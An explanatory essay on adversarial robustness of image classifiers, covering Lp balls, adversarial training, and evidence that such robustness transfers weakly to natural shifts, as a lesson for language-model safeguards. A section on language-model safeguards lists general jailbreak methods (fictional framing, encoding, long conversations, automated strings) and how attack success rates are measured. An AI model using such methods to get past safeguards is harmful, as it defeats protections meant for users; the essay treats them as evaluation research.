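# What the limits of Lp robustness imply for narrowly specified AI safeguards

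## Threat models, specified sets and safeguards

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to cause errors. Early research focused mainly on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to a photograph's pixels too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name a different object, and researchers designed most later defenses to withstand such changes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now have defenses against users who try to obtain harmful text. Their developers must choose which inputs to train and test against, as the image researchers did.

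A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which gives others a standard for judging a defense. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, as when the author of a malicious program needs a detector to classify it as benign. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They also argue that a defense without a threat model is hardly a scientific claim, since no experiment could count against it. If a developer promises resistance to pixel changes up to a certain size and a critic fools the classifier with a larger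 change, the finding is useful but does not break the defense. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

The attacker's capabilities determine the specified set, meaning the inputs, or changes to inputs, against which the developers trained, tested or certified the defense. For example, in *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a standard classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again, the classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker could instead change each pixel of the first photograph slightly. The classifier may also mislabel a pencil sketch of a banana drawn by someone who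 isn't trying to fool it.

### Pixel changes and the Lp ball

To a computer a grey image is a list of brightness levels, commonly whole numbers from 0 to 255; a color image has three such numbers for each pixel. Take an image of three grey pixels with levels (100, 150, 200), and suppose that an attacker turns it into (103, 146, 200). The changes are +3, −4 and 0. An Lp norm reduces such a list of changes δ to a single size:

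‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + |δ₃|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For p = 1, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. For p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the L∞ norm is that change alone, here 4. Two further changes to the same three pixels show why the choice of p matters.

| Change to the three pixels | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
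| (+3, −4, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (+4, +4, +4) | 12 | 6.9 | 4 |
| (+12, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An L∞ limit lets an attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L1 limit allows a large change to one pixel if the others are unchanged.

The Lp ball around an image is the set of all images that differ from it by at most a fixed budget ε (epsilon), measured in the chosen norm. With the L∞ norm and ε = 4, the ball around the three-pixel image (100, 150, 200) contains every image whose pixels lie in the ranges 96–104, 146–154 and 196–204, respectively. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the same budget for large photographs, written as 4/255 because its brightness scale runs from 0 to 1. Researchers settled on budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball.

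Such a ball allows only small changes to each pixel, but it contains too many images to check one by one, so training and testing both rely on search. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for these classifiers, has 150,528 brightness values. If each can take nine levels, the ball contains 9 to the power 150,528 images, a number more than 143,000 digits long. The ball includes the banana photograph with slightly changed pixel values but not the one with the sticker, because the sticker replaces part of the scene and can change pixel levels there by a hundred or more.

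### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to bring down its average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Adversarial training does the same, but on the worst inputs that a search finds inside the specified set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

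min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters, δ a change to the image, S the set of allowed changes and L the loss. E is the expected value over images and their labels. When S is an L∞ ball, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause, and the outer minimum is reached by the network for which this highest loss is lowest on average.

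For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues set ε at 8 brightness levels and gave the inner search seven steps of 2 levels each. With those settings, a search on the three grey pixels would start at a random point in the ball, say (103, 145, 201). For each pixel, the algorithm computes whether a higher or a lower level would raise the loss, and moves the pixel 2 levels in that direction. If the directions are up, down and up, the image becomes (105, 143, 203). The next step would give (107, 141, 205), but 141 is more than 8 below the original 150, so the algorithm puts that pixel back to 142, the edge of the ball. This correction is the projection in the method's name, projected gradient descent. If the directions stay the same for all seven steps, the search finishes in a corner of the ball, at (108, 142, 208).

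The training program then performs the outer update, changing the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered image while keeping that image and its original label fixed. In practice it does this for a batch of images at once. By the time the program returns to an image, the network has changed and the worst point in the ball may have moved, so the search starts over from a new random point.

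If the inner maximum for an image is low enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. This guarantee covers the whole ball, not just known attacks, which is the formula's main attraction. But the search may miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence about attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but weaker evidence about any others. A poor search can also make the training fail. When they used a single large step instead of many small ones, at larger budgets, the network learned to handle the output of the one-step search but had no resistance to the multi-step search, although both searched the same ball.

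Trained with the multi-step search, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack inside the ball. The largest of their networks had reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so the gain in resistance came with lower accuracy on those images. The 45.8% is an estimate of robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change in the set. An estimate from attacks can be too high but not too low, since a better attack might find more errors. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far too pessimistic.

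### Three meanings of robustness

A classifier is robust to changes inside the specified set if it still labels the photograph "banana" after every pixel change within the budget.

Robustness can also mean withstanding unforeseen attacks, which are deliberate attacks of a kind outside the specified set. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define these as attacks that the defense's designer did not know about and that leave the image's true label unchanged. Their example is an advertiser who alters an ad's pixels to get it past a blocker trained on last year's ads. They built attacks on image classifiers from simulated fog and snow, among others. The program that draws fog has adjustable settings, and the attack searches for settings that cause an error. Random fog did little harm to the classifiers, but fog found by the search produced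 confident mistakes. Whether an attack is unforeseen depends on the defense, so the sticker is unforeseen for a classifier trained only on attacks within the Lp ball but not for one also trained on stickers.

Natural shift is a difference between training and deployment inputs that arises without anyone altering inputs to cause errors. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone made them by changing existing images with a defined procedure, such as adding noise or computing an adversarial change. The sketch of the banana is an example of natural shift. There is no original photograph from which to measure its pixel distance, so no value of ε describes it.

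The first ability does not necessarily bring the others with it. Carlini and colleagues give a reason for studying worst cases even where no attacker exists: a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion, whereas a determined search may find the failure. If the search finds nothing, they argue, that is strong evidence against accidental failures too. But this evidence applies only to the inputs searched. A search of the Lp ball around a photograph does not cover sketches, so only a test on sketches can show whether training on the ball helps with them.

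Researchers have assembled several sets of images for such tests, all of them built around ImageNet.

- ImageNet is a collection of 14,197,122 labelled images from the web, by the 2014 count of Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*; classifiers usually train and compete on a part of it with 1,000 categories.
- ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating ImageNet's own collection process as closely as they could.
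- For ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, had paid workers photograph objects in their own homes with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which gave 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them because the makers of ImageNet had told their annotators to take photographs only.
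- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50 black-and-white sketch-like images for each of the 1,000 classes, which the team found by web search and cleaned by hand.

The banana sketch could come from either of the last two.

### Safeguards for language models

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop it from giving harmful output. Refusal training changes the model itself: developers fine-tune it to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For refusal training, these may pair harmful requests with refusals, or give refusals a higher score than answers that comply.

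An input filter is a separate classifier that checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers can also attach an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Each of these learned safeguards has a specified set, though developers usually don't write it as a formula. The set consists of the prompts, answers and attacks that they happened to include in training and testing.

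A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fiction, while others translate or encode it, spread it over a long conversation, or add strings of characters found by automated search. A jailbreak's author has much more freedom than an attacker confined to an Lp ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker is given an image and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Others may change it visibly if they preserve its content, submit any input that looks unsuspicious, or submit any input that carries the content they need. The least restricted may submit anything. A jailbreak's author is close to the least restricted attacker, because the prompt can look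 strange as long as the answer is useful.

Distance is harder to define for prompts than for pixels, because two requests that differ in one word can mean opposite things, and two that share no words can mean the same thing. A threat model for text can still be precise about other things, such as the attacker's capability. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes this capability by the attacker's knowledge of the system, constraints such as a budget for changes, and the computing effort the attack takes.

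The usual measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. If each attempt at a request has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 40% of the time, so the measured rate is eight times higher for the same safeguard. Like robust accuracy, the rate also depends on how well the attacker searches, so a low rate may mean a strong safeguard or a weak attack.

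A model that declines every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, or how often a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process. Over-refusal corresponds roughly to the accuracy that classifiers lose on unaltered images after adversarial training.

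Years of training image classifiers to withstand small pixel changes did little to improve their performance on most realistic image changes. Should we likewise expect a language-model safeguard's success against a specified set of prompts and attacks to be weak evidence of how well it handles requests and jailbreaks outside that set?

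## What Lp training gained on natural image shifts

Adversarial training inside an Lp ball often makes a classifier lose less accuracy when the images change, but it can also leave the classifier less accurate on the changed images than it would have been without the training. Judging whether the training helped in the experiments below therefore requires both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy on the changed images.

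### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical classifiers. The first labels 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of shifted ones correctly, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second therefore loses 14 points to the shift, and the first loses only 5. Someone who ranked them by shifted accuracy alone would mistake the second's higher overall accuracy for robustness.

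This is a practical problem because ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy very well. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard classifiers, trained on ImageNet without specifically aiming for robustness, and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, the set of newly gathered photographs. The classifiers ranged from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to designs from 2019. A single line fits the points almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimals). For ObjectNet, which has odd viewpoints and backgrounds, r² is 0.95. Better architectures raised both ordinary and shifted accuracy but rarely moved a classifier off the line.

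Let acc₁ be a classifier's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data, and β(x) the height of the line at ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness, ρ, is the accuracy on shifted data that the line does not account for:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The line is straight only when each accuracy a is plotted as log(a / (1 − a)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% covers almost four times the distance of a rise from 50% to 55%, since the last errors are the hardest to remove. One of the most accurate classifiers in the study, an EfficientNet trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2 for a classifier with that score. The EfficientNet lost 7.5, so its ρ is 1.1 points. A classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy that lost nothing would have a ρ of 8.6 points.

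A method can raise ρ and still be useless. If it lowers a classifier's ordinary accuracy, the line predicts less of that classifier, which may then sit above the line while doing worse on every test. Relative robustness, τ, guards against this. It compares a classifier f′ that has had the treatment with the same base model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Putting the first formula into the second shows how the two measures are related:

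τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f))]

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness. The second is the change in shifted accuracy expected from the change in ordinary accuracy alone. Adversarial training often makes the first positive and the second negative, so whether shifted accuracy rises or falls depends on which is larger in magnitude. Taori and colleagues count a method as useful only if ρ and τ are both positive.

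### New photographs of familiar objects

Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. Besides standard classifiers, these included 86 with some robustness treatment, such as adversarial training or unusual changes to the training images, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. They measured Lp robustness by averaging each classifier's accuracy over four attacks, two within L∞ balls and two within L2 balls. They then compared how well each classifier withstood these attacks, relative to its ordinary accuracy, with its ρ on natural shifts. Excluding the standard classifiers, the correlation was −0.05 on ImageNetV2 and −0.26 on ObjectNet.

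Two models on their list show what explains the correlation. Both are ResNet-50s, 50-layer networks that researchers often use for comparison.

| | Standard training | L∞ training, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | 62.4% |
| Average accuracy under the four attacks | 21% | about 60% |
| ρ on ImageNetV2, in points | −0.77 | +0.53 |

Adversarial training nearly tripled accuracy under attack, although the test attacks were weak, with L∞ budgets of at most 2/255, half of what the network had trained against. Effective robustness (ρ) rose by 1.3 points, not much more than chance differences between training runs would produce. The list contains three other ResNet-50s with standard training, and their ρ ranges from −0.56 to +0.31, so two networks with standard training can differ by 1.1 points.

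The loss of 13.7 points in ordinary accuracy matters far more. Standard classifiers lose between 11 and 14 points when they move from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, so the line falls by about one point for each point of ordinary accuracy lost. The formula above then gives a τ of roughly 1.3 − 13.7, or −12 points. The adversarially trained network should correctly label about 12 fewer of every 100 new photographs than the standard one.

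The correlation of −0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because nearly every classifier in the study has a ρ within about two points of zero on ImageNetV2. That left little variation for Lp robustness, or anything else, to predict. The shift may also be milder than the raw drop suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was put together and estimated that correcting for them shrinks the drop to 3.6 points. Lp robustness was no better a predictor on ObjectNet, which is a harsher test.

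Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy either. AdvProp, a method that trains on adversarial images alongside ordinary ones, raised a mid-sized EfficientNet's average accuracy under attack from 34% to 51%. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.6% to 82.7%, and its ρ on ImageNetV2 rose from 0.17 to 0.42. Both measures of robustness are positive here, but the benefit on new photographs is less than half a percentage point.

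Most classifiers that compete on Lp robustness are still less accurate on unaltered photographs than their ordinarily trained counterparts. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard with published results for the same architectures after ordinary training. The robust classifiers were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The worst was 20.5 points behind its counterpart and the best was 0.4 ahead. Bunzel did not retrain any of the networks, and many of the ordinary networks' accuracies came from the original training recipe even where a better one now exists, so the gap may be larger when both kinds of network are trained with equal effort.

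VanillaBench measures only ordinary accuracy, so it gives neither ρ nor τ, but it does show how large a gap robust classifiers have to close. A classifier that starts 8.5 points behind needs a ρ of about 8.5 points to catch up on new photographs. The highest ρ that Taori and colleagues list for ImageNetV2 is 2.1, and it came from training a network on extra data.

### Neighboring video frames

Lp training did better where the natural shift resembles what it trains for. Two of the study's test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust (1,109 main frames) and YTBB-Robust (2,530), consist of video frames. Each main frame has up to 20 neighbors that look nearly the same to a person, and a classifier gets credit only if it labels the main frame and all its neighbors correctly. As in an Lp ball, the changes are small and the worst one decides the score, but here they come from the camera and the objects rather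 than from an attacker.

In this test, acc₁ is accuracy on the main frames and acc₂ is accuracy on the worst frame in each group. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average ρ of 6.7 points on the first set and 4.9 on the second. Accuracy under Lp attack now predicted ρ well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70.

But the gain in stability mostly did not lead to higher accuracy. Taori and colleagues computed τ only for variants of ResNet-50. The adversarially trained variants had an average τ of −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Their average ρ was 4.3 and 3.9, slightly lower than the average for all adversarially trained classifiers. If the standard ResNet-50 sits close to the line on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, these figures imply that the robust variants' lower accuracy on the main frames reduced their accuracy under the shift by about 13 points, and their greater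 stability offset about 4 of those points.

A classifier that mistakes a dog for a fox in all 21 frames is perfectly stable. Stability is worth having for some uses, such as object tracking, where flickering labels may cause more trouble than a consistent mistake. For most uses, though, an ordinary ResNet-50 would have been the better choice, even on the worst frames.

### Paintings, toys and sketches

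The results conflict on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic and other renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained in other ways, using ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as a baseline.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| L∞ training, budget 4/255 | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
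| Images repainted in artistic styles | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |

The network with L∞ training has the lowest accuracy in both columns, and its τ is −4.7 points. It also has the smallest drop between the columns, so someone who judged by the size of the drop would call it the most robust of the four.

Larger adversarially trained networks did better. Taori and colleagues tested several that another team had built with extra layers to reduce noise in the network's internal signals. The best of them had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of +5.7 on ImageNet-R, and some adversarially trained networks also gained on both measures on ImageNet-Sketch. An AdvProp network reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the highest accuracy of any classifier without extra training data. These gains were on images far outside any Lp ball. It is hard to know how much of the +5.7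 came from adversarial training and how much from the extra layers, since the ResNet-50 without such layers got worse. Across all the classifiers with some special treatment, Lp robustness correlated only weakly with ρ on ImageNet-R (0.30).

In the last row of the table, DeepAugment and AugMix together added 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and left accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. DeepAugment passes each training image through an image-compression or sharpening network whose weights and signals have been randomly damaged, which distorts the image but leaves it recognizable. AugMix combines simple edits at random. Hendrycks and colleagues take the result as clear evidence against the wider claim that training on artificial changes cannot help with natural ones. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every method that helped against simulated corruptions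 helped on these too.

Their other tests show the limits of the benefit. They trained classifiers on pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada and tested them on shop fronts in France. The standard network's error rate rose from 27% to 57%, and the best augmentation method lowered the 57% by only about one percentage point. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. This kind of augmentation seems to help when a shift changes textures and fine detail, as paint or blur does, but to do little when the objects themselves look different or are in unusual positions.

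How well an artificial test predicts natural robustness also depends on which corruptions it includes. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 artificial corruptions into six groups, putting two together if training on one tended to help with the other. They randomly assembled many small benchmarks and compared how 21 classifiers did on these and on natural shifts. Benchmarks of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.70 with ObjectNet. The average rose to 0.76 with one corruption from each of the six groups, and to 0.80 with three from each. Laugros and colleagues left out adversarial attacks, and they measured robustness as the drop in accuracy without correcting for a fitted line, so their correlations are not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. Still, comparing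 their own benchmarks suggests that a varied set of tests predicts natural robustness better than a narrow set of the same size.

Lp training brought almost no gain on new photographs of familiar objects, made labels on video frames steadier but usually less accurate, and substantially improved some networks' performance on renditions and sketches. "No transfer" is therefore too strong a summary, but the evidence does show that a good score inside the Lp ball is a poor guide to performance on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues are careful not to conclude that research on adversarial examples should stop, since these are a security problem whether or not they are related to natural shifts.

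### Bird recordings

A clear case in favor of adversarial training comes from sound. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize bird species by their calls. The training recordings mostly capture a single bird clearly. The test recordings come from stationary microphones in the field, with wind, other noise and several species calling at once, so the networks face a large natural shift.

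The team turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. L∞ balls and adversarial training work on spectrograms much as they do on photographs. The team measured success by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if, for each species, the network scores recordings that contain it above those that don't.

Averaged over seven field collections, this score rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the better one, a relative gain of 10.5%. In 14 comparisons between a network with this training and the same network without it, the trained version scored higher in 11 and lower in only one, by 0.01. On a particularly noisy collection with many overlapping calls, the better network rose from 0.25 to 0.32. There was almost no gain on the collection where the standard networks already scored 0.68.

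So τ was positive, without the loss that image classifiers usually suffer. The experiment does not yield ρ, which would also require scores on recordings like those used for training. It also does not isolate the effect of the Lp ball, because training perturbed the networks' weights as well as their inputs. Heinrich and colleagues chose the attack budget, 0.1, by its effect on an eighth collection of field recordings, which tuned the method to do well under this sort of shift. That is sensible for a bird detector, but developers of Lp defenses normally set the budget by what an attacker might do.

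The most puzzling result is that adversarial training helped with the natural shift but gave little protection against attacks, even within the Lp ball used in training. On a scale where 1 means that an attack does no harm and 0 that it destroys performance, the better network improved from 0.03 to 0.15 against attacks with a budget of 0.01. At 0.05 and above, every network scored close to zero, including those trained with a budget of 0.1. Perhaps the altered spectrograms served mainly as varied extra training data, much as AugMix's edits do for photographs. If so, the result is a reason to try adversarial training on noisy field data, but it doesn't show that robustness to Lp attacks carried over to the natural shift.

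### Images that divide robust classifiers

ImageNet-R and the video sets test whether a classifier gives the right label. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied whether Lp training teaches a classifier to divide images into categories as people do. Their paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used images on which robust classifiers disagree.

The team began with four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. For each image, they picked two of the classifiers and two categories, such as lion and race car. A search then adjusted the input to BigGAN, a network that generates photograph-like pictures, until one classifier favored the first category and the other favored the second. The team made 1,008 images this way. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image by choosing between the same two categories.

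Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. By contrast, the majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

The design partly forces the first result. The two classifiers behind an image always disagree about it, so exactly one matches whatever a person chooses, and the pair must average 50%. Reznik and colleagues reply that no single classifier had to end up at chance. When they simulated people whose judgments followed one of the four classifiers, that classifier agreed with them at least 85% of the time. This shows that none of the four came close to classifying these images as people do, but the near-chance figure doesn't estimate how often robust classifiers go wrong in general.

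A better estimate comes from 17 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues took from RobustBench and had not used to make or choose the images, so the design does not hold their agreement with people at 50%. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted Lp attacks did not agree with people more often than the rest, although with only 17 models the study could have missed a modest relationship.

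The 14-point gap shows that robust classifiers still differ from people on images outside the ball, even after years of progress within it. But the images are unusual, since a search produced them to make two classifiers disagree. The team also didn't test any classifiers with ordinary training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether adversarial training narrowed the gap or widened it. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite hints that adversarial training may narrow the gap, since people tended to agree with an adversarially trained classifier on small, simple images chosen to make it disagree with an ordinary one.

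### Broader training data

In the study by Taori and colleagues, only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks first trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5, but one trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection had −0.23. On ImageNet-R, ρ varied much more, from about zero to 29.1 points.

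The amount of training data alone does not seem to explain the gains. Taori and colleagues trained networks on smaller and smaller portions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images, and separately on as few as 125 of its classes. The networks' accuracy changed, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't. Because these experiments only shrank ImageNet, they leave open whether size alone begins to matter in larger datasets. The results fit the idea that a model needs new kinds of images to gain effective robustness, and that more images of the same kinds only improve its accuracy.

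Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found more consistent benefits from scale. They trained a large network on between 1 million and 13 million images from the full ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes. On most of the shifted test sets, the network made 20–30% fewer errors when trained on 13 million images with ten times as many steps than when trained on 1 million. A larger network made a further 5–20% fewer errors than a small one given the same data and training time. Very long training on the smaller portions of the data made results worse, so the extra steps had to be combined with extra data.

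Taori and colleagues list five networks pre-trained on the same collection, all with a negative ρ on ImageNetV2. This doesn't contradict the result of Djolonga and colleagues, who counted errors on shifted images. Those errors fall if a network becomes better overall, whereas ρ compares a network's accuracy on shifted images with what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. The five networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 was high, only slightly below the prediction. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a slightly better ρ but much lower accuracy. Someone choosing a classifier for new photographs should prefer the network trained on more data.

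The large gains on ImageNet-R are also hard to interpret, because its renditions may not have been a shift for a network trained on Instagram pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues report that training first on those pictures raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. People post plenty of drawings, toys and tattoos on Instagram, whereas the makers of ImageNet excluded such pictures. When Hendrycks and colleagues instead used the full ImageNet collection, with about ten times the usual number of labelled images, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only 1.1 points.

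Work on CLIP has since greatly strengthened the case for data. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model in 2021 on 400 million web images with their accompanying text. Without using ImageNet's training examples, it matched a standard ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet and was far more accurate on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. In 2022 Fang and colleagues varied how such models were trained, one factor at a time, and traced the robustness mainly to the variety of the training images, with little contribution from the text or the training method. The same doubt applies as with Instagram. Web images include sketches and paintings, so broad data may help partly by making fewer test images unfamiliar, as well as by teaching the model to handle unfamiliar ones.

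## Why robustness to one set of perturbations stays close to that set

Several of the proposed causes of the weak transfer from Lp balls to natural images would operate in any domain, though others depend on images being made of pixels. The weak transfer could still be peculiar to photographs, or to the particular test sets researchers built, in which case we could infer little from it about defenses for other kinds of input.

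### Changes outside the ball

Even if adversarial training kept the loss low everywhere inside an Lp ball, that would not guarantee low loss outside it, and many harmless changes move an image outside the ball. Brightening a photograph by 10% of the pixel range raises each pixel by about 25 levels out of 255, three times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes some pixels along a sharp black-and-white edge by all 255 levels.

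Measuring with another norm doesn't help. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the same brightening of a 224-by-224 color photograph has an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tested classifiers with an L2 budget of only 2. Researchers also can't simply enlarge the ball, because with an L∞ budget of 128 levels, the balls around all photographs contain the same uniformly grey image, which no classifier can label both "dog" and "car".

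This argument rules out a guarantee outside the ball, but a network may still do well there. Singh and colleagues trained networks on L∞ changes of up to 4/255, then attacked them with L2 and L1 changes that go outside the training ball. The table shows ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack. ConvNeXt is a modern network based on the ResNet.

| Version of the network, all with L∞ training | L∞ attack | L2 attack | L1 attack |
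|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| Basic, with different first layers | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Starting from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| The same, with heavy edits to the training images | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |

The basic network begins by cutting the image into separate patches. When the team replaced this step with two layers of small overlapping filters, accuracy inside the training ball hardly changed, but accuracy under L2 attack rose by 11 points and accuracy under L1 attack doubled. The heavy edits in the last row raised the basic network's accuracy inside the ball by about 5 points and lowered it outside by about 4, but they helped the network with overlapping filters against all three attacks. Two networks with similar accuracy inside the ball can therefore differ greatly outside it, depending on which features they have learned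 to use.

### Features that are hard to attack

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue that adversarial training can push a classifier toward spurious features. They call a feature spurious if it merely tends to accompany the label in the training data, as grass accompanies cows, and core if the label depends on it.

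Their theory uses a linear model, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩ of the features x. For one example, the worst squared error that an attacker with budget ε can cause is

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of (y − ⟨x + δ, θ⟩)² = (|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖*)²

The penalty term ‖θ‖* measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attack. For L1 attacks it is the largest absolute weight, for L2 attacks the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for L∞ attacks the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training favors weights that make this penalty small.

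Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly equal in the training data. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature then predicts about as well as a model with a weight of 0.5 on each, but their penalties differ.

| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the core feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 on each feature | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1/3 on a spurious feature with values three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

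Using the spurious feature along with the core feature forces an L1 or L2 attacker to divide the budget. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading the weight doesn't help. The last row shows the exception. If the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature, a small weight on it contributes as much to the prediction, and a fixed budget disturbs it less. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five features, two of them core. Models that used all five were consistently more vulnerable to a break in the correlation between core and spurious features than models restricted to the core ones.

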